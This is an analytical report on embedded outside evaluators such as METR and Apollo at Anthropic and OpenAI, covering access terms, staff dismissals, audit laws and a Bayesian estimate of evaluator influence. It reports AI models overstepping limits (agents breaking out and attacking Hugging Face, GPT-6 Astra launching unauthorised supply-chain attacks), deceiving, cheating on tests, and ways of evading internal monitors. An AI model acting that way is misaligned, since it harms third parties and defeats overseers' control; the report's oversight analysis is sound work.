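Apollo's rules for talking to employees are the most restrictive part of its agreement. OpenAI approves a list of employees in advance. If someone who isn't on the list contacts the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can also ask to speak to people not on the list.

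Apollo can publish what an approved employee says in conversation only if it establishes the point independently or gets a formal attestation from OpenAI, an official statement that the information is correct. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor stopped working for a week in October. If Apollo finds the gap in the monitoring logs, it can report it. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation, and if OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

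The rule has some merit, because employees can be mistaken or know only part of the story, and it protects Apollo from publishing a rumour. But it also lets OpenAI keep an inconvenient fact out of a report when only its employees know it, though its refusal would be visible. Readers would learn little from the refusal unless Apollo could also say what the question was about.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when that information is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can describe how the redactions affect its conclusions and what readers can no longer judge for themselves. It will also list questions it could not assess.

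| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about covert subversion |
| Talking to employees | Much as a colleague would | Mainly people whom OpenAI has approved |
| Control over publication | No veto; redactions in listed categories | Redactions of confidential information |
| Right to comment on redactions | Can say whether they were justified | Can say how they affect the conclusions |
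| Power over a model's release | None announced | None announced |

The two agreements are more alike in their terms on publication than on access. Both evaluators can report an unfavourable conclusion and tell readers that something is missing. But METR can look into Anthropic's safety practices generally, while Apollo has a fixed set of claims to test and needs more help from OpenAI to follow an unexpected lead.

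### Whether this is "employee-like access"

The OpenAI agreements do not keep Altman's promise, by the ordinary meaning of his phrase. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, according to an NPR report republished by Boise State Public Radio. In the terms quoted by thezvi, OpenAI specifically promises Apollo and Transluce "researchers who can provide context", which may explain why Von Arx counted two. She also pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work.

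These limits matter most for problems that nobody thought to put in the agreement. Employees can tell an evaluator what it is missing, as Von Arx said, and might mention a failed safeguard or an ignored warning while discussing something else. An evaluator reading Slack could find a problem even if no one thought to mention it, but would also find plenty of weak evidence. In informal Slack polls at Anthropic, employees estimated that its latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, according to Infobae, and METR gave these answers very little weight.

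thezvi has a broader objection, which is that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A company could pass a test of whether its models hide their reasoning and still skip a review that its own policy requires before a launch. He nevertheless welcomed the agreements, because OpenAI had chosen capable evaluators and useful subjects, and thought they could be a good first step if OpenAI went further later.

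OpenAI answered that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said OpenAI was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, and that it chose the ones most important to the safety claims in question. OpenAI also said the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary safety agreement from September, and thezvi noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge.

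OpenAI has a fair point about usefulness. The researchers who tested its monitoring in the summer had a narrow task and an escort, and they still found flaws that the company said it fixed. When both sides already know a question is important, well-chosen access may be more useful than freedom to explore. But this does not resolve the complaint about the pledge. OpenAI could have said in September that it would offer deep access to selected systems, but Altman promised something that most people would take to be much broader.

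### The three dismissals

By the time the agreements were public, OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees closely involved with the Hugging Face inquiry. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside evaluators. According to thezvi, OpenAI said it dismissed them for inappropriately sharing information during an outside collaboration on safety.

The three employees have focused on what they see as OpenAI's retreat from its promise. Korbak called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. He thinks embedded auditing works only if auditors have the same access as employees, and not if OpenAI hires them for a specific job. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, described seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during the week of the dismissal. Balesni had asked colleagues why these talks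 were happening after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

The dismissed OpenAI employees' account of the negotiations is valuable because they saw part of the process from inside, and it matches the terms OpenAI later announced. But they had just lost their jobs, and their criticism of the agreements doesn't establish why OpenAI dismissed them. If the employees shared information they had no right to share, OpenAI may have acted as many companies would, but the dismissals would be much more troubling if the employees were helping evaluators do work that OpenAI had invited the evaluators to do.

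The effect on other employees may be similar either way. thezvi worries that the dismissals will have a chilling effect, which seems likely because an approved employee who talks to Apollo now knows that OpenAI has dismissed colleagues over their dealings with outsiders. A cautious employee might answer the exact question and volunteer nothing, and an evaluator can learn only what people are willing to tell it. The open letter had asked for protection from retaliation, but neither company has announced a specific protection for employees who speak to embedded evaluators.

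### First findings

On 23 November, METR's list of publications included nothing labelled as a product of the October agreement with Anthropic or the November agreement with OpenAI. The OpenAI agreements were only a week old. METR had published a report on 5 November after almost three months of work with Anthropic's internal data, but Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that this project had begun earlier and was separate from the embedded evaluation (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

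The November report still gives some idea of what such access can produce. METR had benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and interviews with staff. According to Infobae, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought the use of AI explained about 80% of the acceleration, though it was very unsure of that figure.

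Outsiders could not have made this estimate as well from released models. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 times with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's estimate was higher partly because it included newer, unreleased models. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the finding also surprised people at METR.

The finding may have consequences under Anthropic's policy. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who had worked on the Hugging Face inquiry, thought Anthropic had already passed the policy's threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. In September, Anthropic had said its measurements did not show AI causing a sustained doubling of the pace of research. METR's central estimates put AI's contribution slightly below a doubling, but they are uncertain enough to be compatible with either view. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis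 within weeks, including its status under the policy, along with new safety and security measures.

If Anthropic now adds safeguards, METR's report may be one of the causes. It would be hard to say how much the report contributed, because McCandlish also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anthropic started the project because it expected progress to keep accelerating, and it may already have been preparing the safeguards.

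METR admitted that Anthropic's redactions require readers to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal. McCandlish agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to speed up too.

That explanation does not clearly fit any of the three categories reported for the October agreement. Details of how AI speeds up research are not customer data or legal advice, and many of them would not concern a model's architecture. Under a strict reading of the new terms, Anthropic would have to let METR publish more of this evidence next time. Anthropic may have defined the categories more broadly than the press reports suggest, and METR's first report as an embedded evaluator should help show whether it did.

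### Power over release

The announced terms give evaluators no say over whether a model is released. METR can publish an unfavourable assessment of Anthropic without the company's permission, but Anthropic can still launch the model. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow "timely publication" and private interviews with staff. A report published quickly could put pressure on executives before a launch, but neither company seems to have promised to wait for one.

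If Apollo's four months began when it signed with OpenAI, they will end in mid-March 2027, and OpenAI can release models before then. For Transluce's second assessment, OpenAI intends to share information on how test results inform model releases. Transluce could then tell the public whether a bad result has ever delayed a launch at OpenAI, unless OpenAI considers the answer confidential.

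## Why a lab might grant access to an evaluator without influence

Anthropic and OpenAI both let embedded evaluators see internal systems and had staff spend time helping them, but neither gave them any power over a release. A company may therefore have reasons for admitting an evaluator that do not depend on taking its advice. Access can improve the company's reputation, require little effort, or satisfy a legal duty. The company also chooses its testers and may have several others who could do much the same work.

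### Reputation

OpenAI is fairly open about wanting outside testers to improve its standing. It said in its 2025 post on external testing that it invites them partly to "foster trust in the depth of our capability evaluations and safeguards". The Frontier Model Forum also recommends outside assessments, "where appropriate", to build confidence in companies' safety claims. Charnock and colleagues list governments, regulators and customers among those whose trust a company might gain.

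A company can get some of this benefit just by naming the tester. In its November 2025 announcement, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, Google called the model its most secure yet and listed Apollo among the firms that had provided independent assessments. That passage did not include Apollo's findings. A customer would learn only that specialists had examined the model, but would probably assume they were satisfied.

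Safety scorecards also give labs a reason to grant access. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, gives companies letter grades in its *AI Safety Index* (2025). The grades depend partly on whether outsiders test models before release, so a company can improve its grade by inviting them, even if it ignores their findings.

However, companies can launch models without this kind of endorsement. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model (TechCrunch, *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*). xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing any account of its safety tests, although it presented the model as one of the most capable in the world. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI, but the model stayed on sale. Neither launch came with public evidence of outside safety testing.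 Outsiders may have tested the models privately, but the companies evidently saw no need to say so.

The reputational pressure is therefore fairly weak. It also does not explain why a company would choose an evaluator likely to embarrass it. Anthropic invited Apollo back after Apollo advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4. A company that wanted only a respectable name for its system card could have found a more agreeable evaluator.

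A company that wants a good reputation may also take an evaluator more seriously. If Anthropic expects METR to publish a criticism that customers and regulators will read, it has a reason to fix the problem beforehand. The evaluator has this influence only if it can publish criticism and people pay attention to it. An evaluator that needs the company's approval for every sentence can still improve the company's image, but has much less power to damage it.

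### What access costs a company

A company does not give up much by granting an evaluator a week of ordinary access to a model. The evaluator sends questions and reads the answers, while the model stays on the company's servers and the company reveals little about how the model works. The company does not have to promise to act on the results. If the evaluator declines payment, as METR does, the company gets expert work for little more than the cost of running the model.

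A short test is also less likely to produce an inconvenient result. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute took its present name, describes three levels of testing. Light automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and reporting. Standard tests, in which staff work harder to bring out a model's abilities, take one to two weeks. The most thorough tests can take several weeks and may include trials of whether people do harmful tasks better with the model's help.

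AISI planned to move up a level of testing when a result was worrying or surprising. An evaluator that receives a model a week before launch has little time to do this unless the company postpones the release. It may report that something looks odd, but the company can reasonably reply that nobody has shown it to be dangerous.

Deeper access creates more risks and work for a company. Charnock and colleagues say that companies risk leaking trade secrets, using up staff time, and harming their reputations if worrying behaviour becomes public. An evaluator that works with several companies might also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) explains why companies guard the details of a model's design so closely. It cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing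 power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A competitor that learned of one such improvement could save a great deal of money.

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, also worried about theft and tampering during remote tests. In March 2025, they considered on-site evaluation the best format but "currently unfeasible". Nineteen months later, Anthropic gave METR employees office space and company computers. The small burden of granting access may explain a week of testing through an API, the connection through which outside software uses a model, but it does not explain this on-site access well.

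Money is a small part of what a lab gives up, even when it grants deep access. OpenAI could easily afford to let the evaluators use its models for free during the Hugging Face inquiry, but it also gave up researchers' time during a serious incident and showed the evaluators evidence that could have done it real damage. Staff attention and the risk of exposure are better signs of commitment than the value of the free access.

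Companies can use contracts to reduce the risk of embarrassment. In one contract excerpt that OpenAI has published, most confidentiality duties last two years, and those covering trade secrets last longer. If an evaluator waited that long to describe an unreleased version, few people would still be using the model. But contracts do not eliminate the risk. METR's remark about its short test of o3 became a headline, and the press reported Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4 within two days of the launch.

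Companies may also be tempted to show the evaluator one version of a model and sell another. A model that refuses more requests may do better in a safety test but be less useful to customers. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an identification number, which would let an evaluator confirm that it had tested the released model without learning how the company built it. There is no public evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic has swapped versions to get a better result from METR or Apollo. The version of Claude Opus 4 that Apollo received behaved worse than the one Anthropic released.

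### Laws, codes and pledges

A company that has to let someone test its models will do so whether or not it intends to listen to them. Most large companies must have their accounts audited, for example, but this doesn't show that their directors take the auditor's advice on strategy.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring the kind of testing that METR and Apollo do. It describes how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but regulators will presume that a signatory that follows the code complies with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this a strong incentive because companies that choose another route have to prove their compliance separately.

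Under the code, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test their most advanced models, in addition to running their own tests. The risks tested for include loss of control, the subject of much of METR's and Apollo's work. An evaluator is independent if it does not depend on the company financially or operationally and the company does not control its conclusions. The company must also give the evaluator adequate access, information and time, and must not store or analyse the evaluator's test runs without permission.

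There are two exceptions. A company doesn't need outside evaluators if the new model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the full process. It can also proceed without them if it started looking early and still failed to appoint a qualified one, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The code gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable length for most evaluations, not as a fixed minimum. The similar figure in AEF-1 has no legal force. According to Charnock and colleagues, AEF-1 also calls for evaluators to have enough technical access to study the property they are testing.

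American rules have so far been weaker on testing before release. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It applies most fully to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires these companies to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, their approach to using third parties. When they release a new model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved, but they could comply by reporting that none were.

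The law may still make a voluntary promise binding. A large developer must follow the framework it publishes, so if it promises outside testing in that framework, it has to follow through. This gives a cautious company a reason to word the promise loosely.

A July 2025 version of California's bill would have required annual outside audits from 2030, a delay meant to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The legislature left this requirement out of the final law. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, does not require independent audits either, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a guide by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

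Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers. Under SB 315, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor checks whether the company is complying with the law and has adequate internal controls. The auditor could find that a company had skipped a safety test it had promised, but would not necessarily test any model.

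| Rule | What it asks for | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Independent tests of models, with two exceptions | Published July 2025, for companies that sign |
| California's SB 53 | A description of how the company uses outside assessors, and how far they were involved | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar disclosure, but no audit | From 1 January 2027 |
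| Illinois's SB 315 | An annual audit of compliance and internal controls | From 1 January 2028 at the earliest |
| White House Accord | An outside auditor | Signed September 2026; voluntary |

The White House Accord is a pledge that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). No court can enforce it, but breaking a public promise to the president could harm a company in other ways. The pledge may have been one of OpenAI's reasons for signing its November agreements with embedded evaluators.

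Legal duties cannot explain METR's early access, because OpenAI let METR test GPT-4 more than two years before the EU code appeared. As late as January 2026, Charnock and colleagues noted that companies often agreed to outside assessments that no law required. But since the code appeared in mid-2025, it has been harder to tell which tests a company would have allowed without a legal duty.

None of these rules requires a company to choose METR or Apollo. The choice may still reveal something about how the company sees them, but the reason could be a shortage of alternatives. A signatory to the EU code that needs someone qualified to test for loss of control has only a few organisations to ask. Hiring one of them shows that the evaluator has the right expertise, but not that it has influence.

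### Who picks the tester

In all the cases described so far, the company decided which outsiders to invite. The best evidence on how this can affect an inspection comes from pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Many factories there had to submit an environmental audit every year, and each chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator on 473 plants. About half kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A separate team measured pollution again at some plants to check the auditors' readings. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

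Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, while repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was complying. The plants also reduced their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much plants differ from one another), presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report. The researchers introduced several changes together, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from no longer letting plants choose their auditors.

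The comparison with METR is loose. METR takes no payment from AI companies, so it has no fee to lose by writing a harsh report. Its donors and readers value its independence, whereas a factory in Gujarat had little reason to want an honest auditor. Pollution has a true level that another team can measure the next day, but a model's tendency to scheme does not. There is also no evidence that METR or Apollo has ever invented a result.

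The comparison fits Apollo somewhat better, because it is a for-profit company with possible customers among the developers it tests. Even so, Apollo gave Anthropic the harshest advice in the public record. An evaluator can also depend on a company without taking its money. METR needs future access, as its caution in the Hugging Face report showed.

A company's choice of evaluators can distort the picture of a model even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose ten organisations offer to test a model, and five of them have tests that usually find something alarming. If the company invites only the other five, they will all report truthfully and the system card will still look better than it should. To detect this, the public would need to know which evaluators the company turned down, and companies do not usually publish that.

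Several proposals would loosen companies' control. Under a plan published in Tech Policy Press, AI companies would pay into a shared fund for independent assessments, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the first money. This resembles the central fund in Gujarat, except that an industry body would start it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) also discusses how to separate funders from evaluators. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests rotating evaluators so they don't get too close to a company. Rotation would have a drawback in AI, because METR's knowledge of OpenAI's earlier models helps it interpret the next one.

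Illinois has adopted only part of this. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The developer must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can hire a different one the next year, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient even if the contract doesn't reward it.

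### Whether another tester would do

An evaluator may have little counterfactual influence, even when a company uses its findings, if another organisation would have found the same things. Biology and hacking have the most alternative evaluators. The government institutes AISI and CAISI have tested recent Claude models in these areas. SecureBio tested two versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, according to miclchen, and OpenAI has also used the security company Irregular. More than 70 experts from Microsoft's red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, tested GPT-5. But Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, so it is not a very independent check.

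The work of the AI Security Institute (AISI) also overlaps with METR's and Apollo's. AISI listed autonomous systems among its early priorities and has since tested whether models sabotage safety research. It also said it tries to focus on areas where it would not duplicate others' work. If METR or Apollo stopped testing, AISI might therefore do more in their fields, although it would need suitable staff.

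Two launches suggest that companies can release models without a full evaluation from either organisation. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 without an assessment from Apollo, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after only a short test by Apollo and with no published evaluation by METR. AISI had tested both models.

METR and Apollo still do some things that other testers mostly do not. METR measures time horizons the same way for many companies' models, so readers can compare a new model with earlier ones and see how fast time horizons are changing. A tester who worked on a single launch could not provide that comparison. But METR can make most of these measurements after a model's release, so if a company denied METR access before launch, the public would usually still get the figure later.

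Apollo's advantage is its long experience of running similar scheming tests on models from several companies. This helped it recognise that an early version of Claude Opus 4 was unusually deceptive. At that time, AISI had apparently not yet published comparable alignment tests of a Claude model. AISI had such tests by the time of Opus 4.6, so Apollo was probably easier to replace in 2026 than a year earlier.

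Government testers also have advantages that METR and Apollo lack, including access to secret information about weapons and hostile states. But they do not always publish what they find, and a government may have diplomatic or commercial reasons to stay on good terms with an AI company. METR and Apollo can be more useful to the public when they are free to publish, even if a government institute has already reported the same problem to the company.

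METR's reviews of companies' risk reports are probably harder to replace than its tests of new models. Few other organisations have published detailed criticism of a company's whole safety argument, including the parts about its staff and internal monitoring.

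## How far access should change an estimate of influence

METR's reviews of companies' safety arguments have also led to more documented changes than its tests of new models have. The comparison below covers the main cases from 2023 to 2026.

| Evaluator | What it examined | Window | Version | Internal information | Control of publication | Verdict | Documented change by the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
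| METR | GPT-4 | Not published | Early | None disclosed | Non-disclosure agreement | Could not replicate itself | None |
| METR | o3 | 15 days or three weeks | Early | Little | No company approval | Cheated; no significant catastrophic risk | None |
| Apollo | Claude Opus 4 | Not published | Early | Little | Needed Anthropic's permission | Advised against deployment | Retraining, probably already under way |
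| METR | Tests of gpt-oss | No use of the model | Draft paper | Test transcripts, description of training data | OpenAI's approval | None on release | Some tests and text |
| METR | Risk report on Claude Opus 4 | After release | Draft report | Internal evidence, one staff interview | Not disclosed | Very low risk | Correction about training |
| Apollo | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under a week | Early or late (accounts differ) | None disclosed | Not disclosed | Rarely deceptive, but often recognised tests | None |
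| METR | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Two weeks | Early, then final | Checklist, reasoning samples | OpenAI's approval | Low risk | None |
| Apollo | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 days at most | Two checkpoints | None disclosed | Co-wrote the summary | No assessment | None |
| METR | Risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 | After release | Draft report | Private answers to objections | Anthropic's veto | Very low but not negligible risk | Text |
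| METR | Four companies' internal models | Four weeks | Internal | Raw reasoning, incidents | Redactions only | Small rogue deployments plausible | None in the public summary |
| METR | Anthropic's internal monitoring | Three weeks | In use | Internal systems | Not disclosed | Several flaws | At least one flaw fixed |
| METR | GPT-5.6 Sol | Not published | Final | Raw reasoning, incidents | OpenAI's approval | Below the Critical threshold | None |
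| METR and Redwood | OpenAI's internal monitoring | Three weeks | In use | Code, documents | OpenAI's redactions | Several flaws | Flaws patched, by OpenAI's account |
| Apollo | GPT-6 Astra | Three days | Near-final | Reasoning, for two days | Not disclosed | Too little evidence | None |
| METR | Claude Opus 5.5 | Ten business days | Not specified | None disclosed | Anthropic could edit, METR signed off | Preliminary findings | None |

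There is no public record of a company delaying or cancelling a launch because of the evaluator in any of these cases. Nine of the cases were tests of a particular model, and only Claude Opus 4 changed afterwards in a way the evaluator might have influenced. In five of the other six cases, the company changed a document, an experiment or a monitoring system. Companies may have made other changes without disclosing them.

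One likely reason is that reviewers of a paper or a monitoring system list specific faults, some of which staff can fix within days. But if a model does badly on a test, executives can respond only by retraining it, adding safeguards or postponing the launch.

For example, David Rein of METR found that changing one setting disguised activity by Anthropic's coding tool, which made Anthropic's monitors much less likely to check it. Anthropic fixed this within a day, according to *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. METR deserves credit for the fix, but it was easy to make, and Rein suspected that the monitoring system still had at least five to 20 other basic flaws.

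Longer access windows do not seem to have led to more changes either. GPT-5 apparently had the longest documented window of any recent model, according to miclchen, but OpenAI launched it without any known change prompted by METR.

### Turning evidence into an estimate

Bayes' rule says how much a piece of evidence should change someone's estimate:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

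Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 30% means odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Prior odds are the odds someone gives the claim before seeing the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds they should give it afterwards.

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a donor thinks there is a 30% chance that an evaluator will change a decision about a release this year, such as a launch date or a safeguard. The donor also thinks the company would give access to an influential evaluator 90% of the time and to one without influence 60% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 60, or 1.5, so learning that the company gave the evaluator access raises the donor's odds from 0.43 to 0.64, a probability of about 39%.

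Now suppose the donor learns that the company made a disruptive change on the evaluator's advice, such as keeping its own staff from using a model for a month. The donor thinks this is 50% likely if the evaluator has influence over releases and 5% likely if it does not, since the company might already have planned the change. The ratio is 10, so the donor's estimate rises from 30% to about 81%.

| Evidence | Probability with influence | Probability without influence | Likelihood ratio | Estimate, starting from 30% |
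|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 39% |
| No access | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 10% |
| Access the company has to give | About 100% | About 100% | About 1 | About 30% |
| Costly change on the evaluator's advice | 50% | 5% | 10 | 81% |
| No such change | 50% | 95% | 0.53 | 18% |

With these numbers, the donor should change their estimate of influence more after a refusal of access than after a grant of it. An evaluator that no company gives access to probably has little influence over releases, but one with access may still have none.

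Secrecy also makes seeing no change weaker evidence against influence. If companies kept half of their costly changes confidential, the donor would see one 25% of the time with influence and 2.5% of the time without. Seeing a change would still be 10 times as likely with influence as without, but seeing none would lower the estimate only to about 25%, not 18%.

The result for access depends mostly on the 60% chance that a company would admit an evaluator it didn't intend to heed. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that nobody formally expected METR's first pilots to inform a release, which is evidence that this chance is fairly high.

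But access was not automatic. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, reported that METR had tested models before release in the first half of 2023 and seemed to have had no special access since then. If an evaluator without influence had only a 30% chance of access, the ratio would be 3 and the donor's estimate would rise to 56%. With an 85% chance, the estimate would rise only to 31%.

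A ratio of 3 may be more reasonable for the kind of access METR received at Anthropic in October 2026. Few companies would give office space, laptops and internal documents to outsiders they expected to learn nothing from. But a company can learn from an evaluator without letting it affect a launch.

### Why access at a second company adds little

METR says it has partnered with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon to pilot risk assessments. If the donor treated each company as separate evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the estimate would rise from 30% to about 76%. Treating METR's twelve "Partnership" reports the same way would raise it to about 98%, even with no documented change to a release.

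The companies did not decide independently, so multiplying their ratios would be a mistake. They face similar pressure from the public and regulators, and they choose from the same short list of evaluators. They also copy one another. For example, Altman promised to embed evaluators on the same day that Amodei proposed it. So if one company grants access for reasons unrelated to influence, others are likely to grant it for the same reasons.

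The donor should instead ask how likely the second company was to grant access, given that the first already had. If that probability is 95% with influence and 90% without, the second company's access raises the estimate only from 39% to about 40%. The donor also has to decide which company the claim is about, because if OpenAI is willing to listen to METR, that would not prove that Google listens.

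For a similar reason, the donor should not multiply the full ratios for access and a costly change, which would give about 87%. Evaluators usually need some kind of access before they can recommend a costly change, so a donor who knows about the change has already counted most of the access's value as evidence.

### What the evidence supports for each kind of influence

Donors interested in what the public learns can read what the evaluator published, so they need to infer little from access. METR told its supporters that deep access in its study of four companies let it put limits on the risk without the caveats earlier projects had needed.

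Access also produced results that outsiders could not have obtained. 80,000 Hours reported that Rein wrote 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting around Anthropic's monitoring, and that the company's best internal models scored close to chance at telling them apart. This is useful evidence that the models were still poor at planning covert action. Access contributes to this kind of influence only if the evaluator is allowed to publish what it finds.

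METR has also affected how others test models without needing early access itself, and a donor who looked only at its access would miss this influence. According to Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, the British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart used METR's tasks in their pre-release tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. METR told donors in late 2025 that its staff had contributed to AEF-1, the proposed standard for outside evaluations, and to STREAM, a standard for what companies should disclose about their tests. The British institute also used a METR dataset of cheating and other bad behaviour to check how reliably monitors catch it.

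Voluntary access should raise an estimate of METR's and Apollo's influence over releases a little, but several years without a documented effect on a launch should probably lower it by more. The lack of documented effects is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of their conclusions gave companies no strong reason to delay a release. The main exception was Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4.

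### Better signs than access

Some other signs would be much less likely to appear if the evaluator had no influence. For influence over releases, they rank roughly as follows, from strongest to weakest:

1. The company delays, restricts or cancels a release and credits the evaluator's findings. A delay without an explanation is much weaker evidence, because companies postpone launches for many reasons.
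2. The company adopts a costly recommendation, especially one that slows its work or limits how it uses a model.
3. The company gives the evaluator time to rerun its tests on a repaired model before launch. This risks a second bad result when it would be hardest to ignore.
4. The company lets the evaluator publish unfavourable findings. This is good evidence of independence, but the company can still launch the model on schedule.

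Unfavourable publications would come first for influence over what people know. Each sign also needs a check on what the company had already planned.

OpenAI says it has patched flaws that METR and Redwood found in its monitoring. These patches are probably the best example of the second sign, but outsiders don't know how much they cost, and fixing the flaws was not a condition of any launch. METR reran its tests on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before release because of a bug, so donors can learn more from the rerun about OpenAI's willingness to correct a test than about how it responds to bad news.

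### A release that OpenAI did cancel

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it had scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*, a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, says OpenAI's internal tests found that the model did not meet the company's safety standards. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on how it told users about its work. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was also more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra in internal tests.

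An outside organisation, AISI, had found a similar problem, but in the earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in AISI's hacking simulations, run without OpenAI's standard safeguards, GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack on the software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sometimes GPT-6 Astra reasoned that an action was out of bounds and took it anyway.

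These results may have led OpenAI to look harder at whether GPT-6.1 Astra stayed within its limits. But OpenAI already had several tests of whether GPT-6 Astra obeyed restrictions, so it did not need AISI to raise the subject. There is no public evidence that METR or Apollo tested GPT-6.1 Astra, and METR's *Updates*, which run to 5 November, include no report on it.

Outside evaluators may also have played a less direct role. A month earlier, METR and Redwood had described how OpenAI's agents broke out of their limits and attacked Hugging Face, which made it harder to release another model with the same fault. But OpenAI had also experienced the incident itself and faced criticism from many directions, so any contribution from the two evaluators is hard to separate from these other pressures.

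The cancellation suggests that OpenAI is willing to give up a launch when its own tests go badly enough, which makes the lack of a similar decision prompted by METR or Apollo a bit more informative. It also shows how easily donors could give an evaluator too much credit. If METR had tested GPT-6.1 Astra and warned against releasing it, many people would have called the cancellation a success for METR, although OpenAI's own tests might have led to the same decision.

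### What donors and grantmakers have cited

Grantmakers' published reasons for funding METR and Apollo depend less on lab access than one might expect. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,535,480 for Apollo in June 2023, when the organisation was new and had little record. *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* mentions Apollo's plans to study deception and the inner workings of models. *Apollo Research General Support*, which covers a later grant of $2,178,700, also describes Apollo's research and does not mention access to unreleased models. Both descriptions are short, so Open Philanthropy may have had other reasons that it did not publish.

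Open Philanthropy came closer to citing access when it invited proposals for new benchmarks, which are tests that researchers can run on many models. It noted that government institutes had already tested unreleased models with benchmarks it funded, including METR's tasks. This is better evidence of influence than access alone, because the institutes chose to use METR's tasks.

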